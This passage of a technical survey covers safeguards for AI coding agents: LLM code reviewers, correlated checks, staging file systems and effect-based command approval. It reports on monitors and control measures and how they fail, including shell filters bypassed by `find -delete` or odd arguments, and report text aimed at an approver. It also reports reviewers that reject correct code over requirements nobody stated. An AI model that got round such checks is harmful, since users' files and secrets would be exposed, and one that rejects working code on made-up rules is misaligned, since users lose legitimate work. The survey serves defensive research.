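When also asked for explanations and fixes, every model accepted less buggy code and rejected more correct code. The prompt asked for the verdict first, so the request for an explanation and a fix seems to have affected the verdict before the model wrote either. The exact rates are only a rough guide, since GPT-4o, when asked a yes-or-no question, rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval solutions in the first study and 26.2% in the second. All of these models are also older than the ones in current agents.

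The balance matters because most of the code that reaches a reviewer may be correct. Suppose 80 of 100 changes are correct, and the reviewer errs as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the stricter prompt. It would reject nearly all of the 20 wrong changes, but also about 29 correct ones, so about six in ten rejections would be mistaken. An agent that acted on every rejection would often change code that already worked.

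Changing how strict a reviewer is can't eliminate both wrongly rejected code and missed bugs. Some correct code looks more suspicious than some buggy code, so any threshold may misclassify some programs. On QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known defects, Mistral Small 3.1 rejected 40% of the correct programs and accepted 40% of the buggy ones under the same yes-or-no prompt. To reduce both errors at once, a reviewer needs better information, which is probably why having repository access and being able to run code helped OpenAI's reviewer.

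Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 mistaken rejections. Nearly half (48.2%) were claims that the logic was wrong, often with no example to show it. Another 14.1% were based on requirements nobody had stated, 13.2% on boundary errors that did not exist, and 11.7% on misreadings of the description. Complaints about style or speed were much rarer. Even when a model was right to reject a program, its diagnosis was often wrong. GPT-4o described the symptom correctly for 98.2% of the buggy HumanEval programs it rejected, but identified the type of bug correctly for only 59.1%. An agent that follows a wrong diagnosis may repair the wrong line.

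A different prompt can help. The most successful one in the 2025 study told the model to summarize what the program should do, separately summarize what the code does, and then compare the two. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct HumanEval solutions rose to 85.4%, but Gemini's acceptance of correct solutions fell slightly on another benchmark. The study included no buggy code, so it could not show whether the prompt also let more errors through.

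In the 2026 study, when a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, the harness ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written. It overturned the rejection if both versions passed and behaved the same, or if only the original passed. With this check, the average share of correct HumanEval programs rejected across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. Acceptance of buggy code rose slightly for most of the models, for example from 1.9% to 3.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

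That result is somewhat optimistic, because correct programs pass the benchmark's tests by design, and an agent adding a new feature has no such tests. It would be more practical to make the reviewer cite the exact requirement the code violates and give an input on which it fails, as Jin and Chen also suggest. For `stale_pages`, the reviewer would quote "at least 30 days" and name a page that is exactly 30 days old. The harness could then run the function on that page, get an empty list and pass on a complaint that is easy to check against the request.

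### When two checks miss the same error

Suppose the agent's tests miss a share *m₁* of wrong changes and the reviewer misses a share *m₂*. Both miss the same wrong change with probability

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, a miss by one check says nothing about whether the other will miss, and only the first term remains. The second term is the extra overlap. With two checks that each miss 30% of wrong changes, 9% get past both at *r* = 0, and 19.5% at *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 1 the figure is 30%, and the second check adds nothing.

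A reviewer that misses more wrong changes can therefore be the better choice, so a reviewer's score alone isn't enough to choose between them. If one reviewer misses 30% of wrong changes and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the tests, and another misses 50% with no correlation, the second reviewer and the tests together leave fewer wrong changes undetected, at 15%.

The closest measurements of *r* are for programs rather than reviewers. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch decision program, and their versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using five coding agent products, various models and three programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed an entry test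 on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, so no correlation can be computed for pairs that include them. Among the remaining pairs of programs from different products, 87 of 158 had a correlation of 1, meaning both programs failed on the same inputs and no others. The most common cause was a shared geometry mistake. The task required the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

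Having three programs vote on each output still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But one bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. The drop therefore overstates how much voting would help among programs of similar quality.

Using different models helps more than prompting one model differently. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs by twelve models on 224 contest-style problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, but only 24% when one model had written all five. Changing the prompting strategy had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed. If the same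 is true of reviewing, telling the model that wrote the code to act as a strict senior engineer may change the tone of its review more than which bugs it misses.

Using a model from a different developer doesn't guarantee different errors either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A second model's review may therefore become less independent as models improve.

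The overlap also varies widely between pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes four pairs tested on hard science questions. When at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer in 2.1% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the pair. It therefore makes sense to test a particular coder and reviewer together on known bugs.

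Adding reviewers and taking a vote can make the result worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. For code, a single reviewer that supplies a failing input should count for more than several that approve, because the harness can run the input.

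### Do models favor their own code?

A reviewing model might also be too lenient with code that resembles its own. This bias is hard to measure, because a model that rates its own work highly may have done good work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgments of their quality.

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether models prefer their own code, using a neutral model as a baseline. Each model saw two solutions to the same short Python problem, one of them its own, without being told who wrote them. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own solution to DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of the pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's in 63.4%. This difference of 11.8 points was the only clear case of self-preference in the four pairings tested.

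Much of the preference seems to have come from documentation. Claude Haiku's solutions usually contained explanatory text, while DeepSeek's were terse, and Claude tended to prefer the documented solution even when neither was its own. The preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments, documentation and type labels and gave the local variables neutral names. A harness could make the same changes before a review, but comments sometimes explain why the code does something odd, and without them the reviewer might raise another false alarm. The solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines, so the result may not hold for larger changes.

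Many products already review their own work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 pull requests on GitHub that had both an AI author and at least one AI reviewer. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269, including 4,773 that had both kinds of review. GitHub's Copilot reviewed 95.7% of its own AI-reviewed pull requests, while Claude Code's almost always had a reviewer from another product.

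If products were lenient towards their own code, one might expect fewer comments on it. Three of the four reviewers with enough data left more:

| Reviewer | Average comments on its own product's pull requests | Average comments on other products' pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |

For Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q, that is 58% to 65% more. But the typical pull request differed little between the two groups, and a minority with many comments produced most of the gap. The groups may also differ in change size, programming language and kind of project, so Selvanayagam and Ghaleb draw no conclusion about cause. The number of comments also doesn't show whether the comments were right.

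The study also can't separate the effect of sharing a model from that of sharing a product, because two products may use the same model and one product may use several. To separate the two effects, the researchers propose planting known bugs in realistic pull requests and comparing how many the author's own model, a related model and an independent one catch. Running the agent's tests on the same bugs would also give the value of *r* for each reviewer.

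## Holding file changes in a staging layer until they are accepted

The cross-check in the invented project would have destroyed the user's notes if its changes had not been staged. Staging lets `make clean` actually run and an approver inspect the effects while the notes stay in place.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this approach, arguing that people often find it much easier to judge what an action did than to predict its effect from the code. Checking afterwards is risky unless the action can be undone, so they proposed providing an undo wherever possible. Otherwise, the user limits the agent's permissions in advance, for example by letting it read email but not send any. File changes can be undone as long as the old version is kept. The methods below differ in which files they cover and in whether the real files change before the user decides.

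### Git

Most software projects already use git, which records versions of their files. After the agent has worked, `git diff` shows the changes and `git restore` brings back a recorded version. This needs no extra setup, but the agent edits the real files, and git compares them with its records only afterwards.

Those records have gaps. Git keeps versions only of files that someone has added to it. If the project is set to ignore build folders such as `out`, as projects usually are, `out/notes.md` never entered the history and git can't restore it. Git also has no record of files outside the project. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack in their collection reached system files, secrets or the user's other files outside the project. The history itself is stored in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which an agent can delete.

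*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much git leaves behind when it is used to undo an agent's changes. The researchers replayed five scripted agent failures, undid each one, and checked whether the task could continue, with 15 trials per method. After `git restore` or `git reset`, a median of 73 differences from the original files remained, and the task could not continue in any trial. Adding `git clean`, which deletes untracked files, removed the leftovers and let the task continue in 12 of the 15 trials. In the other three, the agent had changed a file's permissions, which git did not restore. `git clean` is also dangerous because it deletes the user's untracked files along with the agent's.

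### A copy of the working folder

A stronger option is to let the agent work in a copy of the project. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent its own copy, where it can run commands without asking. The agent needs the user's approval only to apply its changes to the real project.

Copying sounds slow, but many file systems support copy-on-write: the copy shares the original's data on disk, and only the parts that change take up new space. Zhao timed several ways to copy a project of 1,000 files and 78 MB, in milliseconds:

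| Method | macOS (APFS) | Linux (btrfs) | Linux (ext4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cp -R`, the ordinary copy command | 205 | 9.9 | 30.6 |
| `git worktree add`, a second working folder | 125 | 57 | 64 |
| `rsync -a`, a synchronization tool | 335 | 82 | 93 |
| Aegis OS | 6.3 | 15.6 | 35.1 |

On macOS, Aegis OS is fastest because it clones whole folders in one operation. On Linux, the ordinary copy command is faster because it already shares data where the file system allows (ext4 doesn't). The slowest method takes only a third of a second, so for a project of this size, copying time is no reason to let an agent work directly in the real folder.

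The copy covers only the project, so a script that writes to the user's home folder by its full path would still change the real file. To prevent this, Aegis OS also runs commands in a sandbox that blocks writes almost everywhere else, but a command with a good reason to change something outside the project then fails. A sandbox without a copy leaves the project exposed if it lets commands write to the live project folder, as the kind that coding agents ship with does. When Zhao tested this kind of sandbox, all ten destructive commands aimed at that folder succeeded.

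The user or another agent may also edit the real files while the agent is working. Aegis OS therefore keeps a version of the project as it was when the agent started, and compares both the staged files and the real files with it. If the edits are to different lines, it merges them. If they change the same lines in incompatible ways, it rejects the whole commit before changing any real file.

A clean merge can still break the program, such as when one agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name. To catch this, the user or agent can specify a check, such as compiling the code, and Aegis OS runs it on the merged copy before the commit. It caught every conflict in ten trials of each kind.

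Asking for approval once per commit interrupts the user much less often than asking about every change. Zhao replayed the logs of 52 real agent sessions, with 28,087 tool calls, under different approval rules. Asking about every change would have interrupted the user on 53.3% of the calls, compared with 28.5% using a list of pre-approved commands and 5.0% using a sandboxed copy with one approval per commit. The lowest figure, 1.1%, depends on leases, which let the agent commit for a set time without asking again. The user doesn't inspect changes before they are committed under a lease, so 5.0% is the more relevant figure for a user who wants to see them.

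Even under a lease, Aegis OS always asks the user before it commits a change to a build script or a hook (a script that git runs automatically), because committing such a change causes code to run later. This rule covers the Makefile in the invented project but not ordinary source code, even though the user may run that code outside the sandbox soon afterwards.

### Overlay file systems

An overlay file system lets a command work as if it had a full copy of the files, without copying them all. It places an empty, writable layer over the real files, which serve as a read-only base. When the command reads a file, the overlay looks first in the upper layer and then in the base. When the command changes a file, the overlay stores the new version in the upper layer. When the command deletes a file, the overlay adds a marker there that hides the original. Discarding the upper layer undoes all of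 these changes, and listing its contents shows what the command changed.

The Linux tool `try` packages this for everyday use. The user types `try` in front of a command, reads the list of changed files and decides whether to keep the changes. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) uses the same approach to rerun a script each time its author saves it. In one example, a script is meant to sort photos into folders by year. The folders don't exist yet, so the script renames a photo to a file called `2022` and then overwrites it with the next photo from that year. Because the script runs in an overlay, the author can see the mistake without losing any photos.

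A staging layer protects files only from changes that go through it. The ShellVis prototype runs on macOS, where Horowitz and Heer could not make the overlay the script's root directory, so a script that names a file by its full path bypasses the overlay and accesses the original file.

A single upper layer also mixes the changes from all the commands that ran in it. If the agent edits the Makefile, runs `make clean` and then rebuilds, the layer shows only the combined result, so you can't tell from it which command removed the notes. ShellVis separates the changes by using two overlays. Each command runs in the upper one. ShellVis then records what changed, merges the changes into the lower overlay and empties the upper one for the next command. This attributes most changes to the right command, but it doesn't keep earlier states to return to.

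To keep them, the harness has to freeze each layer and stack a new one on top. Zhong and colleagues found that looking up a file takes longer as the stack grows, and that OverlayFS, the version built into Linux, stopped accepting layers at about 50 in their test. Overlays also make renames inefficient. The upper layer mirrors the folder structure of the base, so renaming a large video means copying the whole file to its new location, even though its contents haven't changed.

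Adding a layer to OverlayFS is awkward too, because OverlayFS fixes its stack of layers when it starts. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), changing the stack while files are open can mean restarting the agent's process, which took between 0.4 and 17 seconds in the paper's workloads. The paper's modified overlay switches layers in 0.19 milliseconds while the agent keeps running.

In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) adapted overlays to agents that try several solutions at once. In their file system, BranchFS, each attempt has its own branch, isolated from the others. When the first branch commits, BranchFS invalidates its siblings because they started from files that are now out of date. BranchFS needs no administrator rights and creates a branch in under 0.35 milliseconds, regardless of the project's size.

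Staging also has drawbacks for the user. Until the changes are committed, programs outside the overlay can't see them, so the user's browser would still show the old pages. After the commit, the user can no longer undo them. In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose that commands change the real files immediately while the overlay keeps the old versions. Committing would then only delete the old versions, and the user could put that off for as long as there was disk space.

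NaSh's undo suits mistakes discovered days later, but by then other work may depend on the change. If the user undoes the installation of one package after installing another that needs it, the second one breaks. Unlike staging, the design also lets changes reach the real folder before anyone accepts them, so a deleted `notes.md` would be missing until someone noticed. NaSh is a proposal without measurements, and its undo seems more useful as an addition to staging than as a replacement.

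### A file system built for agents

Zhong and colleagues presented YoloFS at SOSP 2026, an operating systems conference, as an answer to these problems. This Linux file system sits on top of all the user's files, so it stages changes to the home folder just as it does changes to the project. The agent's commands run with YoloFS as their root folder and cannot directly access the files underneath.

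The staging layer stores the contents of files separately from their names. A flat file store, which is an ordinary folder, holds the contents of each new or changed file under a number. An override tree in memory lists each path that differs from the base and shows whether its contents come from a numbered file in the store or a location in the base, or whether the agent deleted it. A session journal on disk records each change to the override tree. Renaming a file of any size changes entries in the tree without copying the file's contents.

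Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with six system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system. The base contains a folder `a/` with the files `x`, `y` and `z`.

| System call | Journal record | Change to the override tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open `a/x` and empty it | Stage `a/x` as file 1 | `a/x` points to file 1 |
| 2. Write to the open file | None | None; the text goes into file 1 |
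| 3. Delete `a/y` | Delete `a/y` | `a/y` points to nothing |
| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` points to file 1, `a/x` to nothing |
| 5. Create the folder `c/` | Stage `c/` as file 2 | `c/` points to file 2, an empty folder |
| 6. Rename `a/` to `c/b/` | Rename `a/` to `c/b/` | `c/b/` points to `a/` in the base, `a/` to nothing |

In the last step, the entries for `x` and `y` move along with their folder, which leaves this tree:

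```
a/       nothing
c/       file 2 in the store
c/b/     a/ in the base
c/b/x    nothing
c/b/y    file 1 in the store
```

The agent now sees a folder `c/b/` with two files. Opening `c/b/y` gives the text written in step 2. `c/b/z` has no entry, so YoloFS follows the entry for `c/b/` to the base and opens the original `a/z`, which it never copied. On the real disk, `a/` still contains all three files unchanged. For the user's review, a separate program replays the journal and reports the net result: the agent renamed `a/` to `c/b/`, deleted `x` and modified `y`.

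### Snapshots and travel

Overlays slow down as snapshots accumulate because each snapshot adds another layer to search. In YoloFS, a snapshot is instead a marker in the journal. By default, the program that runs the agent's commands adds a marker after each command. The override tree still describes only the current state.

YoloFS also has to keep the old contents. Each marker raises a generation number, and YoloFS labels every file it creates in the store with the current number. If a later command opens a file from an earlier generation for writing, YoloFS makes a copy and leaves the original unchanged. Journal records also include where a path got its contents before the change, so the records between two markers are enough to work out what one command did without replaying the whole session.

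Suppose the journal for the example project holds the edit to the Makefile, a snapshot, the records of `make clean` and a second snapshot. After the command runs, the agent receives a list of changed files. If it sees that `out/notes.md` was deleted, it can return to the first snapshot. The program then rebuilds the override tree from the Makefile edit alone, and the file reappears because no entry hides it.

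Older file systems with snapshots, such as ZFS, discard everything after the snapshot they restore. YoloFS instead adds a travel marker to the end of the journal and keeps the existing entries. The user can still see what the abandoned command did, and the agent can travel forward again if going back was a mistake. When it does, the program replays the edit and the clean, and skips whatever the agent did in between.

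### What only the user can decide

The agent can take snapshots and move between them, but it can't commit changes. YoloFS identifies the agent's processes by their root folder and rejects their attempts to commit, make permission decisions or change the access rules. The user reviews the net changes and commits them, discards them or leaves them staged for later.

A list of changed lines is usually enough to review changes to text and code, but it is much less useful for a spreadsheet. *StagedWorkspace* (2026), a staging system for agents that do office work, therefore shows spreadsheet changes by row and cell and presentation changes by slide.

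Staging can't reverse a read. Once the agent has read a private key, the key is in the model's conversation and possibly on another company's servers. YoloFS therefore checks reads before they happen, using rules that the user attaches to files and folders. A rule can allow everything, allow only reading, allow reading but ask before writing, ask before any access, or deny access. A path without its own rule takes the rule of the nearest folder above it that has one.

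When a command tries to access a path marked "ask", YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. The user can also turn an answer into a permanent rule, which applies to any command that later tries to access the path. A prompt about reading `~/.ssh/id_rsa` is easier to judge than one about a build command that happens to read it.

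In a test on 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task and completed 99% of the tasks. Without YoloFS, it needed 0.9 and completed 98%. Codex, with its own sandbox, also needed 0.4. The test program always chose to allow, so these figures show only how many questions there were, not whether a person would answer them well.

### What YoloFS costs in speed

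Zhong and colleagues compared the staging layer's read and write speeds with those of ext4, the ordinary Linux file system underneath it. The test used a 1 GB staged file and 4 KB requests. "Cold" reads come from the disk and "warm" reads from memory.

| Operation | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential read, cold | 0% | +1% | −3% |
| Sequential read, warm | +1% | −23% | −62% |
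| Sequential write | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Random read, cold | −2% | 0% | −17% |
| Random read, warm | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Random write | −1% | −12% | −84% |

YoloFS stays within 2% of ext4 throughout. BranchFS does badly partly because its designers chose to run it as an ordinary program outside the operating system's core. This lets it work without administrator rights, but each file operation then takes an extra step through that program.

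A longer test followed a real series of changes to the Linux kernel, with a rebuild and a snapshot for each. YoloFS was as fast as ext4 except for the final commit, which took an extra 3.5 seconds for more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug.

YoloFS's developers ran these tests themselves and had to emulate its snapshots on OverlayFS. Still, the results make it hard to argue that staging is too slow. For a small project, even OverlayFS is probably fast enough, since the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. Better reasons than speed to prefer YoloFS are that it separates the changes of each command and covers files outside the project. The main practical obstacle is that it works only on Linux, as an addition to the kernel.

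### Staging a whole task

An agent may also send messages, and steps that each look harmless can be harmful in combination. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, writes a note and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. The agent is supposed to do all of these things, but the key may be copied from the logs into the summary and then into the message.

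They note more generally that no check, however sophisticated, can reliably distinguish a harmful sequence of steps from a harmless one if the two look identical to it. For example, a check on the Slack message has access to the message's text but not to where that text came from.

Their system, Cordon, therefore treats the task as one transaction. File changes go into a staged view that they call shadow state. Messages and other outward actions go into an outbox, where they wait. Meanwhile, Cordon records which results the agent used to produce which others, so that the link from the logs to the message survives even if the summary rewords everything. At the end, it checks all of this together under a rule that one can write as

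commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

*T* is the task, and *C* is the set of constraints at that moment: what the user wants, what the agent may do and what the general policy allows. *E* is the set of outward actions, and *W* and *D* are the files written and deleted. Cordon may commit only if the task satisfies the constraints, every outward action is still waiting, and it can still undo every file change. When it commits, it writes the files and releases the messages. Otherwise, it discards the file changes and cancels the messages.

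To test this, Chen and colleagues wrote 45 risky workflows by combining nine types of existing defense with five kinds of risk. The risks were writing to a sensitive file, doing so through a command, sending out a secret, uploading something derived from a secret, and deleting many files at once. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Existing defenses, which the researchers adapted for the test, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the harm was done, while Cordon stopped all 45.

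The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers designed the workflows around risks that depend on several steps, which is what Cordon tracks, and the defenses it beat were adaptations, not the products themselves. A defense can also stop more harmful actions by blocking harmless ones too, but Cordon didn't lower the agent's success rate on subsets of two ordinary benchmarks. The agent solved 90.0% of the tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one, and all of them either way on the other.

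Some of the rules are fairly crude. Cordon caught the mass deletions because the number of deleted files exceeded a limit. In the invented project, such a limit might block the user's requested removal of a hundred old pages, and it would not single out the notes. Staging preserves the notes until someone decides whether to accept the changes, but the approver still has to know what the user wanted.

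When the user approved everything, Cordon added 22.7% to the average task time, including the wait for approval. Its staging is also less refined than YoloFS's. It copies the working folder before each command, so large projects take longer to start. The two designs address different problems, and it seems a harness could use a file system like YoloFS underneath an outbox like Cordon's.

### When a commit is interrupted

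A commit can do damage if the computer crashes halfway through it. *Resilient Write* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a tool that guards against this for single files. The tool writes the new version to a temporary file, reads it back to check that it is intact, and then renames it over the old one. The rename either happens completely or not at all. The agent can also state which version it expects to replace, and the tool won't overwrite the file if it has changed since. The claimed improvements in reliability rest partly on estimates by a language model, but the method is standard practice.

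Committing many files requires an extra safeguard, because a crash could leave some of them new and others old. Before changing anything, Cordon writes a list of every file it will replace or delete and every message it will send. After a crash, it compares this list with the files. If they are consistent, it completes the commit. If not, it restores the earlier state. If a crash interrupts a command, Cordon can't determine how far the command got, so it leaves that case to a person.

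Messages are the exception. If Cordon had started to send one before the crash, it resends the message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it records the recipient and any available information about the delivery, and someone has to check whether the message arrived.

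## Judging a command by its predicted or observed effects

In a staging layer, `make clean` can run without touching the real files, but an approver still has to decide whether to keep the result. The command itself gives little to go on. The two projects that Wu and colleagues use as an example could have Makefiles that differ in one line:

```make
# Project A
clean:
	rm -rf build

# Project B
clean:
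	rm -rf src .git
```

In project B, `make clean` deletes the source code and the git history, but an approver that reads only the request and the command cannot tell project B apart from project A. Allowing the command in both projects gives a false pass in B, and making the approver strict enough to block it gives a false block in A instead.

Knowing a command's effects isn't always enough to judge it. *SABER* gives the example of resetting a database, which is routine on a developer's machine but can be catastrophic on the live system. The approver also needs to know whether the effects fit the task.

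### Pattern rules and dry runs

Matching a command against a list of patterns is the least computationally demanding way to predict its effect. Zhong and colleagues compared six widely used harnesses and found that most ship with such a list. Codex has 120 default rules in 4,700 lines of code, VS Code Copilot has 122 in 5,600 lines, Claude Code has about 150, and Cursor has none.

In 52 of 290 collected reports of file misuse, a filter contributed to the problem because it matched the text of a command and not its effects. A rule against `rm` doesn't stop `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`, which also delete files. Attackers have also used unusual arguments to make permitted commands write files or run code of their choice. More rules would not help with `make clean`, because the commands it runs are in the Makefile.

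Some tools have a dry-run option, which prints what the tool would do without doing it. `make -n clean` prints `rm -rf build` in project A and `rm -rf src .git` in project B, which is enough to tell the two apart. In the invented project with the handwritten notes, the dry run shows nothing beyond what is in the Makefile, because it doesn't list the contents of `out`. `git clean -n` is more informative because it lists each file it would delete.

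A dry run often shows only the next step. If the Makefile calls a script, `make -n` prints the script's name but not what the script does. Many scripts and programs have no dry-run option, and where one exists, its output is only as reliable as the program that prints it. `make -n` can also execute commands, because a Makefile can mark lines to run even during a dry run. Running `make -n` first is useful in a project the user trusts, but it is weak protection against malicious code.

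### Asking a model to foresee the effects

A language model can make a prediction for any command, even one with no dry-run option. In ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2024), an early example, a model makes up the result of each tool call so that researchers can look for risky behavior without building a real environment. Wu and colleagues point out that such a result reflects what the model expects the tool to do, which may differ from what the code does. A model that hasn't read the Makefile in project B would probably predict that `make clean` deletes compiled files, because that is what the command usually does.

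Later systems use predictions to protect an agent while it works. *SafePred* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a computer, and reports that it recognizes long-term risks better than safeguards that react only to the current action. The paper's failure analysis found that such a safeguard is limited by the model's reasoning and the safety policy it applies.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the idea more skeptically. They compared agents that received no predictions, agents that could consult a prediction as advice, and agents whose actions a prediction could block. On a set of digital workflows, the agents' scores for following safety rules, out of 100, were:

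| Agent's model | No prediction | Prediction as advice | Prediction can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

Advice made two of the models slightly worse. Blocking helped all four, but it used 6.3 times as many tokens, and GLM-5.3-Flash's task-completion score fell from 85.7 to 77.3. On a second group of tasks, in a simulated household, blocking raised the share that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0%, but lowered it for the other three models.

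The predictions also missed many of the risky steps. Overall accuracy could still look good because most steps are harmless, so a model that predicts "no risk" is usually right. Accuracy on risks fell as the models predicted further ahead. Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content. None of these tasks involved approving shell commands, but similar problems seem likely there.

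### Models that simulate a terminal

Terminal simulators test more directly whether models can predict what a shell command does. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, introduces a model trained on more than ten million recorded interactions in terminals and six other kinds of environment. Given the session so far and the next command, it predicts what will appear on the screen. The model is meant for training agents, not approving their commands, but the paper's benchmark measures how accurate current predictions are.

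Another model compares each predicted screen with the real one and scores the prediction on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The average is converted to a scale from 0 to 100. On terminal sessions, the largest Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 57.7, compared with 59.2 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 53.7 for GPT-5.4. At these scores, predictions could still contain many errors, although the scores are not percentages of correct predictions. Across the whole benchmark, predictions scored lowest on factual accuracy.

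An approver would have two further problems. The scoring requires an exact match for anything that follows from the session, such as the text of a file the agent has just written, but only a plausible answer for files that were there before the session, since a simulator can't know their contents. The handwritten `out/notes.md` is one of those earlier files. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also reports that simulations are less faithful when the model doesn't receive a detailed description of the starting state.

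The other problem is that the benchmark scores what appears on the screen, and a deletion may not show up there. `rm -rf out` normally prints nothing, whether the folder held ten old web pages or the user's only copy of a file.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, try to address this by having the simulator keep a record of the current state. Their system, Trace2Env, needs no training. It turns recordings of earlier sessions into a reference book on how the environment behaves, and a model reads this book and its record of the current session before each prediction. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the terminal score from 55.8 to 65.4 and the score for factual accuracy from 41.7 to 50.5. Each prediction took 38 seconds and cost about 19 cents, which is a lot if every command has to be checked.

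The study's examples show the kinds of state a model gets wrong without this help. When asked to predict what installing the Python package pandas would do, GPT-5.6 Sol listed only pandas, with the wrong version. The real command also installed two dependencies that weren't yet on the machine. When an agent typed a long script into the terminal, the model's prediction left out the original command and much of the script.

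An error can also affect later steps. In a text-based household game, the simulator without the reference book accepted an invalid command to put down an object and continued as if the object had moved. Agents completed 97% of the tasks in this simulated game, but when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game, only 3% succeeded. With Trace2Env, the figures were 88% in the simulation and 85% in the real game. A consistent and successful simulated session is therefore poor evidence that the same actions would succeed in the real environment.

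Ragsdale and Boppana (2025), in *ShIOEnv*, directly measured how well models predict state changes. They ran about two million commands on virtual machines, recorded the output and every change, and trained small models on the records. They then tested the models on 357 commands that attackers had typed into honeypots, decoy machines set up to record attacks. The best model predicted the entire result correctly for 48.2% of the commands, ignoring differences in spacing and in specific numbers.

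They scored the predicted state changes by their overlap with the real ones:

overlap = (changes in both lists) / (changes in either list)

If a command deletes three files and the model predicts two of those deletions and nothing else, the overlap is 2/3, or about 0.67. The best model averaged 0.63. It has 220 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so a larger model trained the same way might do much better. But the researchers trained and tested it on the same machine setup, which gave it an advantage that an approver in an unfamiliar project wouldn't have.

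### Running the command before deciding

CAPER is the system by Wu and colleagues, outlined earlier, that replaces prediction with a real run. They published it in October 2026. It handles each shell command in five steps:

1. The harness takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project and has no network access.
2. It runs the command there once, with a tracing tool that records the files the command and its subprocesses open, the connections they attempt and what they print. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
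3. It condenses this record into a short effects report.
4. A separate model, the approver, reads the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a brief reason.
5. On "allow", the harness commits the new state and passes the output to the agent, so the command doesn't have to run again. On "block", it rolls back and gives the agent the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way and not just rephrase the same operation.

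The third step is needed because most of the record is noise, such as a program loading its own libraries. In the tests on SABER, the median record was 62.5 KB and the median report 0.9 KB. Besides changed files, attempted connections and secrets read, the report includes printed output and, for small text files, the changed lines. When a process prints something or tries to send it, the report lists the files the process had already read. It identifies a secret, such as a password, only by its kind. It also states what it leaves out and whether the command finished.

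For example, one agent ran a project script called `check-deps.py`, whose name suggests that it checks dependencies. The report showed that the script had read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and had tried to connect to outside addresses. It had changed no files. The approver blocked the command because reading credentials and contacting other machines went beyond a dependency check. Nothing in the request or the command indicated that the script would do either.

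Under its instructions, the approver must treat everything in the report as evidence and never as a command, because a malicious file could contain text addressed to the approver. It also must not treat the absence of a recorded effect as proof of safety.

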